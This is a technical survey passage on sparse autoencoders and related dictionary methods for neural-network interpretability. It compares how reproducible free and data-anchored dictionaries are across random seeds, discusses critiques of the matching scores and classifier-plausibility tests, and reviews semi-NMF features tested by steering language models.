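Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, which are generated from a number called the random seed. If a different seed leads to a different dictionary, the features a researcher finds depend partly on chance. Fel and colleagues give this as their main reason for anchoring atoms to data. In one example, they trained the same free SAE twice and compared the atoms that mattered most for pictures of rabbits. The second most important atom in one run had no close counterpart in the other; the best match had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

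### Matching two dictionaries

Atoms have no fixed order, so atom 5 in one run may correspond to atom 3,012 in another. The matching score pairs each atom in one dictionary with a different atom in the other, and uses the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity:

S(D, D′) = max over π of (1/k) Σⱼ cos(dⱼ, d′π(j))

Here π is a reordering of the k atoms, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. A score of 1 means both dictionaries contain the same directions. Some researchers report the distance 1 − S instead.

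Suppose two runs learn these atoms:

Run 1: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Run 2: (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1)

The first two atoms of run 1 match the first two of run 2 exactly, in swapped order. The third atoms are perpendicular, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. Every other pairing gives a lower average.

A quicker measure matches each atom to the nearest one in the other run, even if several atoms share the same match. The third atom of run 1 then has a similarity of 0.8 with (0, 1, 0), and the average rises to 0.93. In large dictionaries, the two measures usually give similar results.

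These scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, an average of 0.67 could mean that two-thirds of the atoms reappear exactly, or that every atom reappears with a similarity of 0.67. Second, even unrelated dictionaries score above zero. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to a given atom typically has a similarity of about 0.13.

### How much free dictionaries change between runs

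Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 atoms each on a middle layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. They matched the encoder's weight vectors and the decoder's atoms separately, and counted an atom as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the atoms were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30%.

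They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of the atoms in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so further runs would probably keep producing new atoms.

Many of the unshared atoms were still interpretable. One was active for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the atom was active. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Atoms that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a researcher who trains only one SAE will probably miss some features that are easy to describe.

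Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens, and got an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK runs. This is close to a best case, because they had chosen the settings that gave the highest matching score. Their dictionaries were also half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries.

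The average also combines common features with rare ones, which were less reproducible. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, the 33 most frequently active atoms had an average similarity of 0.96 with their partners, while the 127 rarest averaged 0.51. The feature a researcher wants to study may be rare, as with the refusal direction.

The studies disagree about which type of SAE is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less reproducible than an SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different numbers of unused atoms may explain part of the disagreement. An unused atom keeps roughly its random starting direction. If a fifth of the atoms are unused and match at 0.13, the average match can't exceed 0.83, even if all the others match perfectly.

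Song and colleagues also cite a theorem to explain why TopK should work well. It assumes that different codes with at most K non-zero entries always give different reconstructions. Some finite set of activations then determines the atoms, apart from their order and scaling, provided the SAE reconstructs every activation in the set exactly. The set in the theorem has K × C(k, K)² activations, where C(k, K) is the number of ways to choose K atoms out of k. For 16,384 atoms and K = 20, that is about 10¹³³ activations. Smaller sets may be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that any realistic data set is large enough.

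### The scores for anchored dictionaries

Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same DINOv2 activations with different seeds. In their main comparison, with 2,000 atoms, the average matching scores were:

| Method | Atoms | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | free | 0.539 |
| TopK SAE | free | 0.542 |
| SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty | free | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | free | 0.925 |
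| RA-SAE | within δ of the hull | 0.927 |
| Convex NMF | anchored | 0.933 |

They take a score of about 0.5 to mean, roughly, that half the concepts return and the other half are new and perpendicular to the old ones. The same score could come from every atom turning by about 60 degrees. Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups of atoms in language models, one with close partners and one without, which makes the first interpretation more plausible.

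RA-SAE scores far higher than the TopK autoencoder it is based on. But semi-NMF, whose atoms are not anchored to data, scores almost the same as RA-SAE, so a method doesn't need anchoring to get a high score.

The three methods with high scores also have dictionaries concentrated in fewer directions. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of these squares. The stable rank was between 5 and 7 for these three methods and 142 for TopK. If all atoms have length one, a single direction accounts for about 17% of the total squared length of RA-SAE's atoms, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Good matches are easier to find among atoms that are close together, so this may account for some of the difference in scores.

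### Runs that begin with the same atoms

Brzozowski and Chung object that Fel and colleagues' archetypal runs started with identical dictionaries. Each atom starts as a K-means centroid, and K-means returns the same centroids when it runs on the same data with the same seed. The encoder's starting weights and the order of the data differed between runs, but the matching score compares only decoders. The free SAEs started from unrelated random atoms, so any agreement between them had to come from training.

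Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability from stabilisation. Two runs are stable if they agree at the end of training. They stabilise if they start from different dictionaries and move closer together. Runs that start from the same dictionary can be stable without stabilising, so the final agreement score alone can't show whether anchoring makes runs converge.

Paulo and Belrose describe an earlier case of the same problem. Balagansky and colleagues had matched atoms between SAEs for adjacent layers of Gemma 2. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. The DeepMind team later told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think the successful matching probably depended on the shared seed.

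To test for stabilisation, Brzozowski and Chung tracked the distance between two runs throughout training, using the nearest-atom measure. For the 50-million-token experiment on Pythia-160m described earlier, the results were:

| Method | Distance at the start | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Free TopK SAE, random start | high | about 0.17 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0 | about 0 |
| Archetypal SAE, random start | about 0.88 | about 0.35 |

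The random-start archetypal runs used random values for W and the offsets but kept the same centroids. Their starting distance of 0.88 is about what unrelated directions would give. The runs converged, but they ended about twice as far apart as the free runs. Sharing centroids should have made their results more similar, so this outcome counts more strongly against anchoring.

The random start may have been unusually bad for an archetypal SAE, though. If random weights are spread over thousands of centroids, every atom starts near the mean of the data and is very short after centring, which may slow training. A fairer test would give each run its own k-means clustering, or start its atoms at a different random selection of centroids.

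### Removing the constraint but keeping the start

Brzozowski and Chung also tested the shared start by itself. They used the same shorter runs on DINOv2 and Pythia-160m as for the reconstruction scores, with settings from Fel and colleagues' public notebook. In one version, they started an archetypal SAE at the centroids, froze W and let the offsets grow without limit, so the atoms could move anywhere. In another, they took an ordinary TopK autoencoder and used the centroids as its starting atoms. These two versions perform the same computation and gave identical results, so they count as one piece of evidence. The table shows the distance between two runs (1 − S):

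| Dictionary | DINOv2 | Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|
| Free atoms, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Free atoms, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

On DINOv2, the shared start alone cut the distance between runs by 84%, and adding the constraint made them differ more. On Pythia, two free runs that began with unrelated atoms ended almost as close together as two archetypal runs that began with identical ones.

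Brzozowski and Chung also argue, incorrectly, that δ keeps archetypal runs within 2δ of each other. Because δ limits only the offsets, changes in W can still move an atom anywhere in the centroids' hull. The distances in the table show that the runs did move apart.

The low distances for free atoms with a shared start show only that different data orders don't move the atoms very far from each other, which doesn't establish convergence either. A shared start may help a researcher repeat an analysis, but sharing the finished dictionary would be simpler and more exact.

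Like the reconstruction results, these results come from one image class and one layer of one language model, with short training and untuned settings. Longer training or a different δ could change how the methods rank. But the objection to the original comparison doesn't depend on these results, because runs that start with the same decoder can't show that anchoring makes different decoders converge.

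The geometry doesn't give a strong reason to expect anchored dictionaries to converge. When the data are centred, anchoring still allows every direction in the span of the reference points, and any two anchored dictionaries already satisfy Fel and colleagues' limit on the distance between them.

### How a shared mean raises the score

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin. If all the atoms contain the same large mean vector, they point in roughly the same direction from the origin, even if they otherwise differ. Brzozowski and Chung compare this to a distant galaxy, whose stars appear close together from Earth although they are far apart.

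Suppose two atoms are the sum of a mean of length m and their own unit-length parts, which are perpendicular to the mean and have a cosine similarity of s with each other. The similarity of the whole atoms is

(m² + s) / (m² + 1)

With m = 3, two atoms whose own parts are perpendicular (s = 0) still have a similarity of 0.9. Subtracting the mean reduces it to 0.

This is why centring cut the average similarity between Brzozowski and Chung's centroids from 0.362 to 0.002 for Pythia-160m, and from 0.298 to about zero for DINOv2. They conclude that uncentred activations make any method whose atoms stay near the mean look more reproducible than it is.

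It is unclear whether this affected the published scores. Fel and colleagues report standardising the activations, which would remove the mean, but their public code omits this step. Brzozowski and Chung also object to standardising language model activations, because dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation treats each one as meaningful.

The formula suggests that the mean can explain only a small part of RA-SAE's high score and that the shared start matters much more. An average similarity of 0.298 between unrelated centroids corresponds to m² = 0.42, and with that mean, a score of 0.927 corresponds to s = 0.90. This calculation assumes that all atoms fit the simple model above. Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations in their own comparisons, so the cosine problem doesn't affect their main conclusion.

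### Convex NMF's starting point

Convex NMF had the highest matching score, 0.933, but the same objection could apply to it. Ding and colleagues' original algorithm starts from a k-means clustering. If every run used the same clusters, the runs would begin with the same atoms, much like the archetypal SAEs. Fel and colleagues trained convex NMF by gradient descent and don't say how they initialised it, so the score could reflect either a shared start or real convergence.

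The meaning of semi-NMF's score of 0.925 also depends on how the runs were initialized. If each method's runs started from different random dictionaries, something other than anchoring must have made semi-NMF converge, such as its penalty or its low stable rank. If the runs shared a start, neither score is strong evidence of convergence. Repeating the experiment with several unrelated starts and recording the distance during training would settle this.

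Building atoms from data doesn't by itself ensure that different runs find the same atoms. Archetypal analysis also builds its atoms from data, but runs from different initializations can end in different local minima.

### Aligning the encoder with the decoder

Anchoring isn't the only way to make SAEs more reproducible. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, leave the atoms free and constrain the encoder instead. Let d be an atom and e the encoder's weight vector for it. They require that

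e·d = 1

Suppose an activation is exactly α times the atom d. Ignoring the constant offsets, the encoder computes e·(αd), which equals the correct code α because e·d = 1. If e·d were 0.5, the code would be half as large as it should be.

Training learns an unconstrained vector u for each atom, and the encoder then uses

e = u + ((1 − u·d) / ||d||²) d

For example, with d = (0, 2) and u = (3, 1), u·d is 2 and ||d||² is 4. The formula subtracts a quarter of d from u, giving e = (3, 0.5) and e·d = 1. The part of e perpendicular to the atom can still take any value, so the encoder can learn to ignore other features that overlap with this one.

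In existing SAEs, the product e·d tends to be close to either 1 or 0. Atoms with a higher product were more likely to have a close match in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and tended to have somewhat better descriptions (0.32). Brzozowski and Chung suspect that atoms with a product near 0 are mostly artefacts of training.

With 65,000 atoms and K = 20 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, aligned TopK autoencoders from different seeds were closer to each other than standard ones were throughout training. The researchers plot this improvement but don't give a number for it. Aligned training also left almost no atoms unused, while standard ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 atoms left about 20% unused. Unused atoms lower the matching score, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer of them rather than from better agreement among the rest. Measuring only atoms that are active in both runs would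 separate the two effects. The tests covered only two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

### Agreement as evidence that a feature is real

Researchers care about reproducibility partly because they hope that features found in several runs are real. If runs with unrelated starting points find the same atom, it probably comes from the data rather than from chance, but agreement between runs that share a starting point doesn't provide this evidence.

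Song and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions, three of them present at a time. With 16 atoms, a TopK autoencoder reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. Agreement between runs followed the same trend as this similarity during training and reached similar values, so it was a good guide to accuracy.

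It was less reliable when the number of atoms was wrong:

| True features | Atoms | Similarity to true features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many atoms as features, several atoms can match the same feature, and different runs may learn different atoms for it. The dictionary is then accurate but only moderately reproducible. Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so we can't tell from a low reproducibility score whether the atoms are wrong or there are too many of them.

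For matched atoms from Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues also had a language model rate how similar the two descriptions were in meaning, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. A high matching score therefore means that the two runs found atoms with similar meanings.

But two runs can learn the same wrong features. In the earlier example with two features and four activations, the best dictionary limited to one atom per activation consists of two mixtures. Every run that reaches this optimum gets a perfect matching score, but neither atom is a true feature. Principal component analysis is also almost perfectly reproducible, although its components often combine several features.

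Features that always occur together cause the same problem. If dogs never appear without grass, SAEs with different seeds may all learn a merged dog-and-grass atom, because merging lowers the loss in every run. In the artificial tests above, Song and colleagues chose the features in each data point independently at random, so the tests couldn't reveal this kind of shared error. Training on different data would be a better check than changing the seed, since pictures of dogs indoors would favor separate atoms for dogs and grass.

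## Whether the features match known concepts and affect the model's output

Separate runs can agree on the same wrong atom, so researchers also need to check a dictionary against independent knowledge. For an image classifier, they can use its last-layer weights, which determine the directions that raise each class's score. Fel and colleagues compared atoms with these weights and tested whether atoms could separate known objects in collages. A more direct test is steering, or adding an atom to the model's activations and observing how the output changes.

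### Alignment with a classifier's weights

A classifier's last layer has one weight vector vᵢ for each class i, and the class's score is vᵢ·a plus a constant, where a is the activation. Adding t times an atom d to a therefore changes the score by t(vᵢ·d). This change is zero when d is perpendicular to vᵢ and, for a given length of d, largest when d points along vᵢ.

Fel and colleagues find the best-matching atom for each of the c classes and average the results:

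Plausibility = (1/c) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢ·dⱼ

If all the vectors have length one, a score of 1 means that every class has an atom pointing in the same direction as its weight vector. For example, suppose two classes have the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary contains the atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0). The first atom is the best match for both classes, with inner products of 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.7.

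These are the scores for ConvNeXt, by number of atoms:

| Dictionary | 512 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free TopK SAE | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| A-SAE (δ = 0) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

In ConvNeXt's 2,048 dimensions, 512 random directions would score about 0.07 and 32,000 would score about 0.09. The free atoms score about twice as high as random directions. Making the dictionary more than 60 times larger doesn't raise their score, while the anchored dictionaries improve as they grow.

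With 32,000 atoms, the loosest constraint scores highest, above the strict A-SAE, and the free autoencoder scores lowest, so neither closeness to the data nor freedom from it explains the result on its own. The score also doesn't rise steadily with δ. With 512 atoms, δ = 1 scores lower than the free autoencoder, and with 32,000, δ = 0.1 scores slightly lower than no relaxation.

With the largest dictionaries, the methods rank in a similar order on the other two models, but the effect of δ varies. On ResNet50, A-SAE scores 0.61, RA-SAE with δ = 1 scores 0.62 and the free autoencoder scores 0.31. On ViT, the scores are 0.37, 0.50 and 0.29. The comparison doesn't include DINOv2, the model Fel and colleagues used for their main table.

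Much of the archetypal SAEs' advantage may come from their starting point. Training a classifier pushes the activations of each class towards that class's weight vector, so the centroid of a cluster of rabbit activations should already point partly towards "rabbit". Archetypal SAEs start with such centroids as their atoms, and a larger dictionary starts with more of them. Training an unconstrained autoencoder from the same centroids would help separate the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint. Fel and colleagues don't report this comparison or the centroids' own scores.

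The offsets in RA-SAE could also have turned the atoms towards the classes during training. On ConvNeXt, the scores of 0.40 and 0.56 correspond to angles of about 66 and 56 degrees. An offset of length 1 can turn an atom by 10 degrees only if the atom is no longer than about 5.7, whereas a typical standardised activation has length 45. So if the offsets caused the improvement, the atoms must be short because they average rather different activations.

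### What a plausibility score leaves open

An atom that is too broad can get the same score as one that is too narrow. An atom that mixes four perpendicular class vectors equally has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them. If a class vector is itself an equal mixture of four perpendicular parts, such as a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, an atom for one part also has a cosine of 0.5 with the class vector. A dictionary that correctly separates the parts would therefore score half as much as one with a single atom per class.

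When there are fewer atoms than classes, atoms that mix classes can even score higher than atoms that match single classes. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 perpendicular class vectors and a dictionary has 500 atoms. If each atom matches a different class exactly, half the classes score 1 and the others score 0, for an average of 0.5. If each atom instead points halfway between its own pair of classes, every class scores 0.71. It would help to know how many different atoms are the best match for at least one class, and how well a few atoms together reproduce each class vector.

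Standardising the activations can distort the comparison too. If S is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, an atom d in standardised coordinates corresponds to the direction dS in the original ones. Its effect on class i depends on vᵢ·(dS), not vᵢ·d. Fel and colleagues' definition doesn't include this conversion, so unless they applied it separately, the score compares directions in two different coordinate systems.

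### Separating objects in collages

For the second test, Fel and colleagues generated pictures of objects with Midjourney, an image generator, and arranged them in collages of four different objects. They made twelve datasets, such as gems, birds, playing cards and watches, each with 9 to 20 objects. Each has 2,000 training and 2,000 test images. A vision model turns each collage into a single pooled activation, and the dictionary has exactly one atom per object.

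An atom detects an object if its code is above some threshold λ when the object is present and below it otherwise. The accuracy for object j is

max over i and λ of P((zᵢ > λ) = yⱼ)

where yⱼ records whether the object is in the image. The test chooses the best atom and threshold for each object separately. These are the average accuracies for two of the four models:

| Method | Atoms | DINOv2 | ResNet50 |
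|---|---|---|---|
| A-SAE | anchored | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| RA-SAE | within δ of the hull | 0.945 | 0.960 |
| Semi-NMF | free | 0.830 | 0.833 |
| TopK SAE | free | 0.814 | 0.815 |
| PCA | free | 0.798 | 0.829 |
| K-means | averages of clusters | 0.768 | 0.762 |
| Convex NMF | anchored | 0.765 | 0.758 |

These accuracies look high partly because most objects are absent from any one image. If a dataset has c objects and each image shows four, always answering "absent" is correct 1 − 4/c of the time. That is 0.56 with 9 objects and 0.80 with 20. Setting the threshold above every code gives the answer "absent" for every image, so even a useless atom reaches this accuracy.

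Convex NMF seems to do hardly better than always answering "absent". On ResNet50, it scores between 0.764 and 0.766 for animals, birds, cards and watches. Fel and colleagues don't list the number of objects in each dataset, but with 17 objects, always answering "absent" would score 0.765. If we use convex NMF's average on DINOv2 as a rough baseline, the TopK autoencoder achieves about 21% of the possible improvement and A-SAE about 78%.

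An atom that merges two objects would also achieve an accuracy of 0.81. Suppose there are 17 objects and one atom is active whenever a ruby or an emerald is present. As a ruby detector, it is wrong only when an emerald appears without a ruby, which happens in 19% of images. It is therefore right 81% of the time for each gem, even though it doesn't distinguish them. This doesn't show that the TopK atoms were merged, but the score is compatible with rather poor separation.

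### Why anchoring can't be the whole explanation

Convex NMF also has anchored atoms, yet it has the lowest score, so anchoring alone can't explain A-SAE's success. The geometry also suggests that suitable anchored atoms exist. Suppose the pooled activation is the sum of four object vectors, and all combinations of objects are equally likely. Let oⱼ be the vector for object j. The average activation of images with object j, minus the overall mean, is

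(1 − 4/c)(oⱼ − the average of the other objects' vectors)

After centring, this is an anchored atom. If the object vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the atom's inner product with an activation separates images that contain the object from those that don't, even if no image shows the object alone. Convex NMF could use these atoms too, so its low score probably comes from its training or its codes.

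A-SAE, unlike convex NMF, has an encoder, and it differs from the TopK autoencoder in its starting atoms and its constraint. The high score could depend on a combination of these differences. As in the comparison with class vectors, the missing control is an unconstrained autoencoder that starts at the centroids. The results don't suggest that relaxing the constraint helps here, because A-SAE scores slightly higher on average than RA-SAE on all four models.

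The test is also much easier than interpreting a large network. The researchers know the correct number of atoms, and each object has its own place in the collage, whereas a dog in a set of photos might always appear on grass. With at most 20 objects in hundreds of dimensions, there is no need for superposition. The results are encouraging for A-SAE, but they don't show whether it can separate thousands of overlapping features.

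Fel and colleagues also show groups of related DINOv2 atoms. One group covers hand positions, such as hands in pockets or on another person's shoulder, and another covers the undersides of birds, zebras and aeroplanes. They chose these examples themselves and didn't have people or a language model rate a random sample of atoms.

### Atoms that cancel each other

An atom's normal effect can depend on which other atoms are active. Suppose two atoms nearly always appear together and point in partly opposite directions. In ordinary activations, each cancels part of the other, so steering by amplifying just one could push the network's activations in a direction that rarely occurs.

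Fel and colleagues measure how much atoms cancel each other, which they call negative interference. For every pair of atoms, they multiply the pair's inner product by the sum of the products of their codes over all activations. They keep only the negative results and compute a norm of the resulting matrix. RA-SAE scores 0.012 on DINOv2, compared with 136 for the TopK autoencoder. Semi-NMF scores 0.005, so free atoms don't have to cancel each other. The measure grows with the size of the codes, so comparisons between methods are uncertain. It also doesn't show whether any atom affects the network's output.

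### Semi-NMF on language models

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2, and tested the resulting features by steering. They presented the work at ACL 2026. Shafran also led the study of local regions described earlier, but from here on "Shafran and colleagues" refers to the semi-NMF work.

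They factorised activations from inside the MLP, the part of each layer where every neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's value, to the residual stream. If a row of A contains the values of all the neurons for one token, the MLP's output is that row multiplied by a matrix V, whose rows are the neurons' output vectors. An atom d is a combination of neurons, and its effect on the residual stream is dV.

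Shafran and colleagues start from random values and use Ding and colleagues' alternating updates. They also make each atom sparse by keeping only the p% of its entries with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero. For example, keeping half the entries of (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7) gives (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7).

This sparsity rule limits how many neurons belong to an atom, whereas an SAE limits how many atoms are active for a token. Limiting the neurons makes more sense inside an MLP than in the residual stream, because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

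Shafran and colleagues argue that their features are easier to interpret because the codes show which tokens contributed to each atom. SAE codes also show which tokens use an atom, but the link between tokens and atoms is more direct in semi-NMF because the codes determine the best atoms through least squares, before the method removes the smaller entries.

### Detecting concepts

To name an atom, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, the texts with the largest codes and asked it to describe what they had in common. It then wrote five sentences that expressed the concept and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the atom and any token's activation. The detection score is

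log(average for concept sentences / average for neutral sentences)

If the averages are 0.4 and 0.2, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Averages of 0.04 and 0.02 give the same score, so the score measures the ratio between the responses, not their size.

The tested dictionaries had 100 to 400 atoms. In most layers, more than 75% of the semi-NMF atoms had a positive score. A positive score is a fairly low bar, because an atom with a meaningless description would have roughly an even chance of getting one. The examples from Llama included atoms for the word "resonate", for implementing or establishing something, and for historical documents.

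The researchers compared these atoms with two kinds of SAE. Semi-NMF performed better than SAEs they trained on the same data and activations, with the same number of atoms. It was comparable to or better than public SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which other researchers had trained on MLP outputs. The descriptions for the public SAEs came from the website Neuronpedia, so differences in how the descriptions were written may have affected this second comparison.

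### Steering the output

For the steering test, Shafran and colleagues gave the model the prompt "I think that" and added a feature while it generated text. They used seven strengths, chosen by how much the feature changed the model's next-token predictions. Because some features suppress a concept, they also tried each feature with its sign reversed at each strength. With eight samples per setting, this gave 112 texts per feature.

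GPT-4o-mini gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the concept and one for fluency. The main result is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low. For example, a text with a concept score of 2 gets 1.33 if its fluency score is 1, and 0 if its fluency score is 0. The researchers kept the best result for each feature across all strengths and signs.

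The supervised baseline was difference-in-means. For each concept, Shafran and colleagues generated 72 sentences that expressed it and 72 that didn't, and subtracted the second group's average activation from the first's. They compared this baseline with 100 semi-NMF atoms, 100 atoms from an SAE of the same size and 100 random atoms from the public SAEs.

Shafran and colleagues report that semi-NMF beat the SAEs at steering in every layer they tested, in both Llama and Gemma. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, even though difference-in-means was given examples of each concept. They plot the scores but don't state them in the text, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to judge. In early layers, features often produced the intended concept but made the text less fluent.

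For later layers, the test is easier than it first appears because GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most directly. It would describe a feature that promotes words such as "rain" and "storm" as weather, and the test would then check whether adding that feature makes the model write about weather. Success shows that the feature has a coherent effect on the output, but not that the model normally uses it for weather. The researchers used this procedure for all methods, so it doesn't obviously favour semi-NMF.

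The small dictionaries also limit the comparison, since all the semi-NMF dictionaries had fewer than 500 atoms and the steering test used 100. Each atom in a small dictionary may cover a broad concept, which is easier to express in a short text than the narrow concepts in a large SAE. Including an SAE of the same size partly controls for this. Shafran and colleagues leave scaling to thousands of atoms for future work and suggest that gradient descent may suit it better than the current updates. They also compared the language model's ratings with people's on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8, which is good agreement, though the sample is small.

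*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another reason why individual SAE atoms may steer poorly, namely that a single atom may cover too little of a concept. Groups of SAE features that are active together captured concepts and relations more fully than individual features did, and amplifying these groups changed the model's answers predictably. Free atoms can therefore affect the output when amplified in groups.

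### Neurons for the days of the week

Shafran and colleagues tested weekday features without relying on a language model's ratings. They found atoms for all seven days and identified which neurons these atoms shared and which belonged to only one day. They then amplified each group in GPT-2 Large after the prompt "I think that" and measured the change in the model's score (logit) for each day's name.

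| Amplified neurons | Change for the matching day | Changes for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the shared neurons raised all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons for a single day always raised that day's name most and lowered the others, except that Thursday's neurons also raised "Wednesday" and Saturday's also raised "Sunday".

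This supports the idea that related concepts share one direction and differ in smaller ones, as in Zhang and colleagues' model of fruit concepts. It also shows why the number of atoms matters. When Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF again to the atoms, with fewer atoms each time, the atoms for individual days merged into atoms for parts of the week and then into a general atom for days.

### What steering implies for anchored atoms

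Semi-NMF's success is evidence for factorising activations, but not for anchoring atoms to them. Its least-squares update can give an activation a negative weight, so an atom can subtract what several examples have in common. Setting an atom's smaller entries to zero can also move it out of the activations' span. Fel and colleagues do anchor their atoms, but they didn't include a steering test.

Difference-in-means is closer to an anchored atom of centred data, which is an average of some activations minus the overall mean. The two have the same form if the neutral sentences' average is close to the overall mean. Difference-in-means often steered no better than semi-NMF, and Shafran and colleagues suggest that unrelated concepts in the example sentences remain in its average, especially in early layers. Grass remains in an average of dog activations for the same reason. An archetypal SAE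 might avoid some of this problem because it learns the weights instead of weighting every example equally.

The earlier experiment with regions in Gemma-2-2B supports averages more, since the regions' centres alone worked almost as well as whole regions for changing facts about cities. But this isn't a direct test of anchored atoms either, because the centres start as k-means averages and training can move them.
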